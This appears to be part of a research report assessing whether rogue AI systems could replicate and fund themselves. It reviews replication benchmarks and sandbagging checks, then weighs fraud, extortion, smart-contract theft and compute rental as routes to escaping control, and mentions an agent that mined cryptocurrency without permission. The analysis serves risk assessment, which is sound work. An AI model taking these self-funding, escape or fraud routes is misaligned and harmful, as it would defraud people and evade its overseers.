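Models tested in the third quarter of 2025 were best at the early stages of replication, obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to install copies of themselves and keep control of the machines. AISI judged that models were improving at these skills but were unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions. It had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

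Models score best at "obtaining money and compute", but in these tests that mostly means dealing with simulated people and companies. A simulated cloud provider can show whether an agent fills in the forms correctly. It provides little evidence about how a real provider would react to a new customer with an odd payment history, or how long that customer would keep the account. This is probably also the domain where the tests differ most from the real world, so the scores don't necessarily contradict the idea that money and accounts are the hard part for a rogue AI.

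AISI's figures end with models from 2025, which were weak at installing copies, and newer models are probably better at it. In the Palisade Research experiment described earlier, Anthropic's newest Opus model usually set up a working replica on a hacked machine. But that experiment ended once the replica worked, so it didn't test whether anyone could keep one running for months.

In November 2025, METR assessed the risk of rogue replication from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and models that might follow it within six months. METR estimated that the model could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 42 minutes half the time, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. Extrapolating the trend aggressively gave an upper estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Even at that level, a model would probably fail more often than not at tasks longer than 20 hours. METR's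 examples of such tasks include setting up model inference that survives hardware failures, which copies running on unreliable machines would need.

METR concluded that rogue replication was very unlikely within the six months it considered. One reason was that agents tend to do worse in messy real situations than on software tests. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR expected that agents would need to be far more reliable when trying to avoid fraud-prevention teams and the police.

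The six months have now passed, and the best models can finish almost all of METR's software tasks. This makes METR's argument about limited software skill much weaker. Its argument about hostile conditions still stands, but is based on general experience with agents, because METR did not test one against a fraud department. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances without independently verifying them, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published assessment.

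### From separate steps to a whole chain

RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately. AISI treats a model's failure at a required part as evidence that it cannot replicate, but cautions that a model that can do every part might still be unable to replicate.

Suppose an agent has to complete five steps, from getting money to starting a new copy, and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five in about 33% of attempts (0.8⁵). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert around half an hour. Given five independent tasks of that length and only one try at each, it would therefore fail at least one about two times out of three.

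A second try at each step raises the success rate per step from 80% to 96%, and the rate for the whole chain to about 82%. If the agent could keep retrying forever with no penalty for failure, it would eventually finish.

But some failures expose the agent, for instance when a provider recognizes a fraudulent application and bans the customer. Let *s* be the chance that a try succeeds and *e* the chance that a failed try ends the whole attempt. An agent that otherwise keeps trying gets through a step with probability

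*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *e*).

If an AI succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a step (*s*), and 50% of its failures are fatal (*e*) while the rest let it try again, it has about an 89% chance of completing each step and a 55% chance of completing all five. The chance of completing all five rises to 88% if only a tenth of failures are fatal, and falls to 33% if every failure is. Tests usually measure *s*, while *e* depends on how banks and cloud providers respond.

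The steps probably aren't independent, because a capable agent tends to do well at all of them and a confused one badly. If each step has a success rate of 80%, the whole chain could work 80% of the time, with the same attempts succeeding at every step. It could also never work, if every attempt fails at exactly one step but the step varies between attempts. The separate scores alone can't rule out either extreme.

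Retries are also not independent of earlier attempts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that agents in hacking exercises often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they failed to correct their errors or switch strategies. A second try helps such an agent much less than the calculation above assumes.

An average score can hide a step that almost always fails. If an agent succeeds at four steps 95% of the time and at a fifth only 5% of the time, its average is 77%, close to the 80% in the first example, but it completes the whole chain in only about 4% of attempts. A single figure such as AISI's 60% is therefore little help in judging whether an agent could get from its first money to a working copy on a rented server.

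Earlier steps can also make later ones harder. In a component test, the agent usually starts with whatever it needs, such as a funded wallet or a working login, but in the real chain it has to use what the previous step produced. Spending money from fraud may attract attention, and a provider may close an account opened with false information just after the agent has finished moving the weights.

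Failing a test is evidence that an agent can't replicate only if replication really requires the step it failed. An agent doesn't need to pass an identity check if a person opens the account for it. Black and colleagues recognized this when they warned that replication could soon emerge "with human assistance". The failed know-your-customer (KYC) test is therefore much better evidence about agents acting alone than about agents with human help.

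A test may also fail to bring out a model's full ability. METR found that DeepSeek-V3's performance depended heavily on the scaffolding around it, and did only basic work to improve that performance. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its test runs for signs that models had reasoned about sandbagging and found none, though a model could sandbag without writing that reasoning down.

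Pan and colleagues think companies have underestimated their models' ability to replicate. In their trials, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves, even though public rankings placed the underlying models well below some that OpenAI and Google had found incapable of most replication tasks. The team's changes to the scaffolding, which made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked, may have helped.

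However, their systems also faced a simpler situation. The researchers had already set up the target virtual machine with basic software, and what Pan and colleagues call "resource acquisition" meant logging in to it. They argue, fairly, that the copying was harder in their task because the replica had to work just like the original. But a system that can log in to a prepared machine may still be unable to rent one, so the results don't contradict a claim that models would struggle to get resources for themselves.

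### What companies now test before release

When OpenAI released GPT-4o, its Preparedness Framework had four risk categories, and replication tests were part of the one called model autonomy. A "high" rating in any category would have delayed the release until safeguards lowered the risk to "medium". Pan and colleagues report that the framework at that time listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk.

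In its November 2025 safety report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI rated the model on AI self-improvement instead of replication, in line with the demotion of replication described earlier. The model fell short of the "High" threshold.

Google made a similar change. Its 2023 Gemini report had a separate test for "self-proliferation", but the summary of Frontier Safety Framework results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers four other areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment (roughly, a model appearing to share its developer's aims while pursuing others). Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the critical level in any of them. Anthropic has also dropped replication from its ASL-3 thresholds.

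The remaining categories still cover much of the technical work in replication. A model that could install copies of itself on well-defended machines would probably also score highly on hacking or AI engineering. But those categories don't require tests of whether a model can earn money, open an account or pass an identity check, so a company could follow its framework carefully and still know little about the steps that involve dealing with other businesses.

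Release thresholds also do little to control small open-weight models. A company can withhold an unreleased model or cut off customers who use a model over the internet, but neither measure removes copies of weights that people have already downloaded.

### Results for models small enough to disperse

Nearly all the results on acquiring money and accounts come from frontier models that could not run on a home computer. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are closed models, so their scores apply most directly to an agent that pays for access to one. For an agent that runs on its own copy of a model's weights, these scores are at best an early indication of what smaller models might do later.

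It is difficult to estimate how many months models that fit on one gaming card lag behind the leading models. In early 2025, METR found the best open-weight models about six months behind the leading models on its tasks, and AISI later put the gap in general performance at four to eight months. But the open-weight models closest to the frontier are very large. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, as much memory as fourteen high-end gaming cards have together. A model that fits on one card is further behind, and neither estimate measures how much further.

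Small models have been tested on copying, and a 14-billion-parameter model occasionally succeeded in the Fudan trials. Pan and colleagues found that no model they tested with an average below about 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, replicated successfully. Palisade's results with a newer 27-billion-parameter model show that small models have improved since those trials, so the minimum size for copying has probably fallen. But none of these experiments tested whether a small model could earn money or become a cloud provider's customer.

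DeepSeek-V3's weaknesses suggest how a small model could fail when trying to acquire compute. METR saw it repeat the same failed action many times, invent program outputs and make mistakes in simple arithmetic. These are all serious problems for an agent handling money. Repeated sign-up attempts might trigger a security check, and an agent that invents a payment confirmation may wait indefinitely for a server it never rented. METR thought that further training for agent work could help considerably, and newer small models have had more of it.

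The task could also become easier without any improvement in the models. In 2023, agents had to use websites designed for people, but developers have since published many tools that connect agents directly to services. AISI examined over 1,000 such tools for finance and found that the share of new ones that let an agent carry out transactions, such as transfers and trades, grew between December 2024 and July 2025. Tests based on ordinary websites may therefore overstate how hard it is for an agent to handle money, although a direct connection usually still requires an account.

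Speed is another obstacle. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, and its success rate rose only modestly beyond 5 million. Suppose a small model needed 5 million tokens for a comparable task, but wrote only a tenth of them and read the rest. A copy running on Zhou and Freeman's fifteen linked TV boxes, which produced 0.39 tokens per second, would need about 15 days just to generate those 500,000 tokens. A gaming card producing 22 tokens per second would need a little over six hours. A dispersed population trying to open an account would therefore do better to leave the attempt to a copy on one of its few good machines.

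## How an AI could earn or steal its first money

To rent its first machine, a dispersed population needs only a small sum, which one lucky sale or theft could provide. To keep the machine, it needs a steady income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on AI systems that could pay for their own operation, write the break-even condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*inf + *C*tool + *C*cloud + *C*tx + *C*retry.

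Expected revenue has to cover inference, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts. A copy on a hijacked computer avoids most of these costs because the computer's owner pays for the hardware and electricity, but it has to pay them all once it moves to a rented server.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI agents can do paid remote work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations and web applications, which The Decoder values at $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a pass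 rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The rates look less impressive when compared with the costs. The table is based on the assumptions that every project pays $600 and that clients pay nothing for work they reject.

| Model | Acceptable projects | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
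| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

Most attempts didn't reach the limits, so some of these agents may have earned slightly more than they spent. Qu and colleagues read the evidence more favorably and think agents can already earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks, though they acknowledge an "evidence gap" between benchmarks and continuous work in real markets.

An agent could improve its odds by taking only jobs it can do, but it would have to know which ones those are. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a frontier agent. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was below standard. An agent that misjudges its own work this badly would keep delivering substandard work to clients, and a freelancer whose clients reject five out of six jobs doesn't stay on a platform for long.

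The tests also leave out much of what a freelancer does. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer has to find the client, agree on a price, handle revisions and get paid.

Speed is a smaller obstacle than it might seem, at least on a good machine. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, an agent running Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 43.4% and wrote 8.5 million tokens, or about 70,000 per task. A gaming card producing 22 tokens per second could write one task's worth in about 53 minutes, while Zhou and Freeman's fifteen TV boxes would need about 50 hours. But a model small enough for the gaming card would probably pass far fewer of the tasks.

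Simpler work pays very little. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents per post. At 500 tokens per post, the TV boxes would take a month to write that many.

### Running a business

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, have let a Claude-based agent called Claudius run small shops in Anthropic's offices since 2025. The first version lost money. The Decoder reports that it turned down $100 for a product worth $15. One employee got $200 out of Claudius by claiming it had promised a discount, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

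The second version of Claudius did better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes switching to newer models, showing Claudius what it had paid for each item, and making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Losing weeks became rare. The required checks helped more than a second agent that Anthropic added as chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

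Claudius still depended on people to stock the fridges, approve purchases and step in when customers misled it. At one point both agents were ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. Futurism recounts that when Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar setup with $1,000, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and went broke. A rogue copy would have no friendly staff to help it, and its customers would have more to gain from cheating it.

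Andon Labs has since tried a larger business, giving an agent called Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with a lease of $7,500 a month (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It was still losing money in September, judging by the SFGATE article that Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) is based on. Rent would account for $30,000 of the four-month loss, an expense an online business wouldn't have. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports a better start there, but it covers only the first two weeks, which is too short to tell whether a café can cover its lease.

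Results in simulations are much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The best models can evidently manage stock and prices over a long period. The simulation doesn't include a payment company that might close the agent's account.

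Trading requires no customers, but it does require capital. An agent that started with $100 and earned an excellent 30% a year would make $30 in its first year. There is also little evidence that agents trade well. Robinhood, a US broker, reported that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for AI trading agents by July 2026, with an average of about $1,000 in each. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cautions that this figure does not show how many accounts were active or profitable.

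The record in cryptocurrency is worse. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 AI-labeled crypto projects and found that most of the investment agents did not trade on their own. Eleven agent treasuries together had paper gains of over $30 million, while buyers of the associated tokens lost $191.7 million.

### Automaton and other agents meant to pay their own way

In February 2026, a developer named Sigil Wen announced that he had built the first AI that earns its own existence and replicates without a human. The project, Conway Research's *Automaton*, is an agent harness that anyone can download. When its owner first starts it, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to sign up for Conway's services, and starts following the owner's initial instruction. It then pays for model requests, servers and web addresses from the wallet. It pays in stablecoins, tokens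 tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services automatically.

The agent uses a frontier model when it has enough money. As funds fall, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, then cuts inference to a minimum while it looks for any source of income. It stops when the money runs out. A successful agent can copy itself by renting a new virtual machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing an initial instruction for the copy, which then has to support itself. The built-in rules forbid fraud, spam and breaking into other systems, but someone who downloads the code can change them.

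Automaton is mainly a harness-only agent, since it buys access to models. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post on the site of the crypto exchange OKX, describes the code as an open "body" that depends on Conway's closed, paid platform for inference, accounting and servers. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports a related objection from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that an agent can hardly be sovereign if it runs on models from centralized companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

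There is no good evidence that any Automaton agent has made a profit. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports his claim that thousands of agents were running. That number comes from copies checking for software updates, which they can do without earning anything. Wen was vague about which agents earned money, saying that those with profitable strategies had reason to keep them secret and that most attempts fail. The clearest record of money changing hands in the interview is of Wen paying the agents' bills. They were using up $1,000 of server credits within minutes, and he had maxed out personal credit cards to keep buying more.

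Six months later, Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* still described how the agents were supposed to earn money and gave no figures for what they had earned. A promoter should be able to document earnings by publishing a profitable agent's wallet address, since payments to a crypto wallet appear on a public ledger. Outsiders would then have to check that the payments came from customers and not from the owner, and that a person wasn't making the decisions. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* mentions the difficulty of ruling out human decisions as a limit of its own data.

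Other experiments had similar results. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped in a project that funded each agent with a deposit, although users shut some of them down early. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relays an account of a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five ran out of money, and one was reportedly still freelancing after five months. The article warns against relying on a single survivor and on methods without peer review. Even if the account is accurate, the survivor had covered its own costs, which is much easier than paying for a successor.

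Researchers have also tested software that lets servers use cryptocurrency to pay for their own hosting and rent more servers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes running the software against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server-rental market. Like RepliBench's simulated providers, a replica market can't show how real hosting companies would react.

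The people who launch such agents may want a share of the income. Qu and colleagues distinguish copies that keep all their earnings from copies that share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect arrangements that reward developers to appear first. Paying a backer would lengthen a rogue population's payback time, but the backer could supply the start-up money and a verified identity.

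### Fraud, extortion and theft

An agent could also steal money. In email payment fraud, criminals impersonate a supplier or manager and persuade a company to send them money. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion in losses from this crime in 2023. A copy that took one hundred-thousandth of that would have $29,000, far more than most of the agents above started with.

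Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated the computing power that disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and similar campaigns would need if they used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, an old type of Nvidia data-center chip, would cover even his upper estimates for every campaign. Writing emails takes particularly little computing power. A 200-word message is about 270 tokens, so even the fifteen TV boxes could write around 125 a day.

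It is less certain that a model of that size writes well enough, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven it. He cites a 2024 study in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. He adds that several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since passed Claude 3.5 on a public chatbot ranking, so a model on one good gaming card can probably handle the writing. But the ranking measures what chatbot users prefer, and a fraud also involves answering an accountant's unexpected questions.

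The effect of language models on the economics of crime is clearer in extortion. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and preparing the attack. Human criminals usually have to choose between tailoring an attack to one rich target and sending the same attack to many poor ones, because tailoring takes skilled labor. A language model makes tailoring cheap, so small targets can become worth attacking.

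Carlini and colleagues searched a public archive of half a million company emails for sensitive information. This cost $60 to $100 with inexpensive language models and $1.50 with a conventional tool, although the model found about twice as many passwords. The researchers consider some of their attacks still too expensive to use widely, but expect falling prices to change that.

They also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail, income drops by only 10%. This is reasonable for a gang whose failed attempts have no further consequences, but less so for a rogue AI that runs on hijacked machines. A victim who receives an extortion demand learns of the break-in and may then clean the machine the AI's copy is running on, even if they pay.

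An AI could steal from smart contracts without deceiving anyone. These are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds automatically, and a flaw in one may let an outsider take the money. Anthropic tested ten frontier models on 405 contracts in the SCONE-bench benchmark. With eight attempts per contract, the models produced working attacks on 207 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds.

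Anthropic then had GPT-5 and another model search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or about eight cents per contract. Better and cheaper models would increase that profit. But the contracts' developers and rival thieves can run the same search, and once someone fixes or exploits a flaw, there is no money left for anyone else to take.

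The project page for *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent that adjusts its strategy to increase its income may drift toward illegal work if that pays better. The agent experiments above suggest that lawful work pays badly enough to make this a real concern.

An AI can also make money directly from hijacked machines, for instance by mining cryptocurrency, as an experimental agent called ROME did without permission. It would earn very little this way from weak devices.

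### Getting paid and keeping the money

The copy must also be able to collect the money it earns. Qu and colleagues list identity verification, puzzles meant to block bots, and rules against automated accounts among the barriers on online platforms. Every model AISI tested in RepliBench failed even a simulated identity check. A platform may also let an agent register and work, then ask for identity documents only when the agent tries to withdraw its earnings.

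Payment companies can also delay the money by holding a new seller's earnings for days or weeks, or by freezing an account whose transactions look unusual. A legitimate business can send its records and wait, but a copy of the AI on a hijacked computer may lose access to that computer before the money arrives. Another copy could still collect the money if the two share account details.

Cryptocurrency avoids some of these problems. Whoever holds a wallet's key controls the funds, and the network can't shut the wallet down. Qu and colleagues note that some model and cloud services already accept cryptocurrency, so the copy might not have to convert the money. But most clients and fraud victims pay through banks, and the exchanges that convert bank money into cryptocurrency generally check their customers' identities. Transfers are also visible on the public ledger, and the companies behind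 the main stablecoins can freeze tokens they link to crime.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but whoever administers its server can still shut it down. Qu and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text the agent reads to make it transfer funds. A rogue copy that lost its savings this way couldn't ask a bank or the police for help.

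### What a freely downloadable skill can earn

If a small open-weight model becomes good enough at a task for clients to pay for it, anyone, including companies with efficient chips and no need to hide, can download the same weights and offer the same service. Competition then pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that cheaply copied agents will lower human wages for standardized digital tasks; the same competition would also lower the agents' own earnings.

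Prices for model output have already fallen. By Puri's figures, GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, while GPT-4.1, which performs comparably on many benchmarks, costs $8. At that price, the fifteen TV boxes would earn 27 cents a day and the gaming card about $15. Output from a small open-weight model would probably have to sell for much less.

A copy on hijacked hardware can make money at a price that only just covers a lawful competitor's costs, but this advantage doesn't produce sustained growth. If the price of a model's output fell to the cost of producing it on a rented H100, a fleet of two million hijacked devices, with the output of about 40 H100s, would earn roughly enough to rent 40 H100s. Renting them would double the population's output, but the copies on the rented chips would earn only their own rent, leaving nothing to rent more. The only surplus would be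 the income from the hijacked devices, which wouldn't grow with the population and would shrink as owners cleaned their machines.

This argument depends on prices having fallen, which can take a while. At ten cents for a 500-token blog post, the agent that Qu and colleagues describe was earning $200 per million tokens, 25 times the price of GPT-4.1's output. An early seller can collect that difference until others notice it. A copy might also have a private advantage, such as a strategy nobody else has found. So wage competition is a strong argument that a small model couldn't live on lawful work for long, but it gives little reason to doubt that one could earn a few hundred dollars once.

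Lawful competitors can also sign contracts, give refunds and build a reputation under one name for years. A rogue copy that loses its account has to start again with no reviews, so it would usually have to charge less than they do for the same work.

The wage limit doesn't apply to theft, because victims don't compare prices, but a rogue AI would still compete with human criminals who can download the same models. Puri expects criminals to use open-weight models more because hosted services monitor their customers. If persuasive fraudulent emails become very common, companies will verify more payments and each email will bring in less.

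Stealing also gives someone a reason to investigate. Few people would look into an account that earns $15 a day from translations, but a company that loses $29,000 will call its bank and perhaps the police. That money might pay for a first rental many times over if the copy could spend it before the bank reversed the payment. To live on theft, the population would have to keep stealing, and because its copies run the same model and have much the same habits, investigators who had solved one case would recognize the next more easily.

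## What rented hardware costs, what it adds and when growth pays for itself

Renting one H100 costs about $71 a day at late-November 2026 market prices. Each step up in hardware multiplies that bill, and the extra chips are worth renting only if they bring in more than they cost or make something new possible.

### The price of a chip

In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the rental price of one A100, an older Nvidia data-center chip, at $1 to $2 an hour, and of two H100s at $5 to $8. The H100 figure still holds outside the biggest providers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 per H100-hour on 28 November, or $5.90 for a pair. The A100 figure looks slightly low for Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists prepaid reservations of the 80-gigabyte version at $2.21 an hour.

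The same chip can cost several times as much at one provider as at another. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found H100s for $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of transactions at smaller providers stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In July, Google listed a server with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or about $11 per chip, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

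Old chips normally get cheaper to rent, but between January and late October 2026, rents rose by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. These figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A population that waited for cheaper hardware would have ended up paying more. It might still have gained from waiting for better small models, since a newer model can do the same work on a cheaper chip.

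### From one chip to thousands

The market prices in the table below are EconoTimes' November figures. The AWS prices are for prepaid reservations. The H100 price is from October, and the B300 price is from AWS's price list before its October update. "Copies" means agents that each work on their own task at about 10 tokens per second.

| Rented hardware | Market price per hour | AWS price per hour | Largest open-weight model | Copies at once |
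|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 (80 GB) | $3 | $6 | Qwen3.5-122B at half a byte per parameter (61 GB) | 50 |
| Two H100s (160 GB) | $6 | Not listed as a pair | Qwen3.5-122B at about one byte per parameter (119 GB) | 100 |
| Eight H100s (640 GB) | $24 | $48 | Kimi K2.6 (520 GB) | 130 |
| Eight B300s (2,304 GB) | $87 | $112 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,560 GB) | 180 |
| 96 B300s | $1,042 | $1,348 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,200 |
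| 4,000 B300s | $43,400 | $56,160 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 90,000 |

One server can run 180 agents from a single copy of the weights in memory because its chips process requests from many agents in a batch. This makes each agent cheap to run, but all 180 stop when the provider turns off the server.

The counts are rough. The B300 counts come from an OpenZeka benchmark in which eight B300s ran Kimi K3 on 64 simultaneous requests, at about 1,800 tokens per second in total. The H100 counts start from Zhou and Freeman's conversion, which implies about 1,300 tokens per second for their Gemma model, and assume that speed is inversely proportional to the number of parameters a model uses per token. The size and hardware needs of Kimi K2.6 come from the hobbyist site Local AI Master.

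Real agents would probably get less out of these machines, because OpenZeka's requests were only 128 tokens long and an agent in the middle of a task has to keep a long history in memory. The cloud provider Lambda tested Kimi K3 on 16 B200s with inputs of 8,192 tokens. The system served 32 requests at once, at 9.3 tokens per second each. That is two requests per chip, about a tenth of the number of copies per chip in the table.

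A population can run one of the best models that anyone can download on its first eight-B300 server, which rents for about $87 an hour. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Tencent's Hy4 highest among large open-weight models, and the cloud provider Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on a single such server. Renting a hundred or a thousand more servers would let the population run more copies of the model but wouldn't give it a better one.

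That price depends on access to the newest chips. Hyperstack, another cloud provider, measured Kimi K3's weights at 1,561 gigabytes and says the model needs at least eight B300s or sixteen B200s. It ran the model for $64 an hour on spot capacity, which is cheap because the provider can take the machine back. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* spreads one instance of the model across 32 of the older H200s, which would cost about $220 an hour at November prices. Northflank notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use, but that advice is for companies serving many customers.

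Twenty H100s rented one at a time from different providers have enough combined memory for K3, but they couldn't run it at a useful speed. Featherless explains that a model's total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs, and the number active for each token determines how much calculation it does. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the ones it uses change from token to token, so all of them have to be quickly accessible. If K3 were split across the internet, it would spend most of its time waiting, as the TV boxes did.

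### More copies or a stronger model

A better chip lets the same model do the same kind of work faster and in more copies. That is enough to make some new activities possible. At 10 tokens per second, a copy can answer a chat message in seconds, finish a sign-up before the verification code expires, and retry a failed task many times a day. But if the model doesn't know how to repair a broken server, it will mostly repeat its mistakes faster. In METR's test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from extra tokens, which is consistent with this.

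A larger model can be significantly more capable. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* compares K3 with GLM-5.2, the 744-billion-parameter model from Anthropic's replication trial. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, the two are almost level, at 93.5 and 91.2. On DeepSWE, a coding test, K3 scores 67.5 and GLM-5.2 scores 46.2. The gap is widest on SWE-Marathon, which has longer programming tasks, where K3 scores 42 and GLM-5.2 scores 13. This comparison probably matters most here, because keeping rented servers running for months is also a long task. On τ³-Banking, a set of banking tasks, K3 leads by only 33.4 to 26.8, and both models fail most of the time.

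Moonshot had an interest in a good result, and it took both of GLM-5.2's coding scores from that model's own release announcement. The two models also differ in ways other than size. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks directly behind K3.1 Pro and Hy4 on Artificial Analysis' list, though it has only 552 billion parameters plus a separate 196-billion-parameter memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. At half a byte per parameter, both would take about 374 gigabytes and fit on eight H100s, which together rent for $24 an hour. A larger model helps, but a population that could only afford a modest server wouldn't be as far behind as the parameter counts suggest.

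For $87 an hour, the population can run either about 180 copies of K3.1 Pro or, on 29 separate H100s, about 1,450 copies of the compressed Qwen model. The Qwen copies would write more fraudulent emails, but K3.1 Pro would be better for hard problems, except those where success is easy to check, such as finding a password that opens a file. For those, many weak attempts can sometimes replace one good one.

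### Regained power or a successor

A small model that rents a server and starts K3.1 Pro on it has not become stronger. Its own weights are unchanged, and a model that another company trained on other data now makes the decisions. Whether the rogue AI has regained its power depends on where the larger model's weights came from.

Suppose the population descends from a large model that somebody stole from an AI company, or that copied itself out. After losing its servers, it survives only through small models on home computers. None of those machines could run the original, but storing it is easy. Its 1.6-terabyte file fits on one ordinary hard disk, or in 1.6-gigabyte pieces on a thousand machines, with spare copies in case some machines disappear. The small models would have to keep the file intact, possibly for months, without being able to use it. If they did, and eventually rented a suitable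 server, it would be a full return to power, because the original would run again with whatever aims it had before.

The more likely source is a public download. At 10 gigabits per second, downloading K3's weights takes about 21 minutes and costs around $30 in server time. In tests by Palisade and Anthropic, agents installed models other than themselves, but the researchers had told them to. Neither group tested whether the new model would continue a plan that the installing agent had come up with itself.

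Aims written down in the harness may carry over quite well to a new model. An agent that a person launched with instructions to earn money and spread could swap its model, and the new one would read the same instructions and notes. But the new model might refuse to follow them. In Palisade's first-stage runs, the larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time and the newer 27-billion-parameter one 19%, so a small model's stronger successor may turn down work that the small model accepted. However, Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, and an agent could ask again.

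Aims that a model acquired in training, however, don't transfer, because they are in its weights, which stay behind. The small model can describe its aims to the larger one but can't make it adopt them. K3.1 Pro might pursue aims of its own, behave as Moonshot trained it to, or tell someone what it had found on the server. AI developers face a version of this problem with their own models but have far more means of solving it, so a small model that understood the problem might prefer to stay weak.

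This may not hold the population back for long. The small model might not plan far enough ahead to see the risk. It could also use the stronger model as a tool, sending it separate technical questions while keeping control of the money and passwords, though it would then have to judge answers it couldn't have produced. And if some copies hand over control while others hesitate, the ones that hand it over may earn more and outnumber the rest. For the people trying to stop it, whether the stronger model would continue the earlier plan mostly affects how likely the handover is. A capable model with money, accounts and no responsible operator is dangerous either way.

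### Why scattered chips are bad for training

Fine-tuning could partly solve this problem, because a population could train a larger model to share its aims. It could also try to train a better model from scratch. Both need more memory than inference does, and large training runs also need fast links.

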